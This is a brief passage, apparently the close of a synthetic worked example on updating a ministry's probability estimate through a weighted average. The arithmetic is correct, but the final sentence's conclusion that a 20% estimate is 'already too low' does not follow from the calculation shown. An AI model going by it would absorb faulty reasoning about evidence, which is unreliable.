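0.25 × 44% + 0.75 × 12% = 20%

If the ministry would keep its estimate at 20% after not seeing the sign, that estimate is already too low, and the ministry should raise it before the result comes in.
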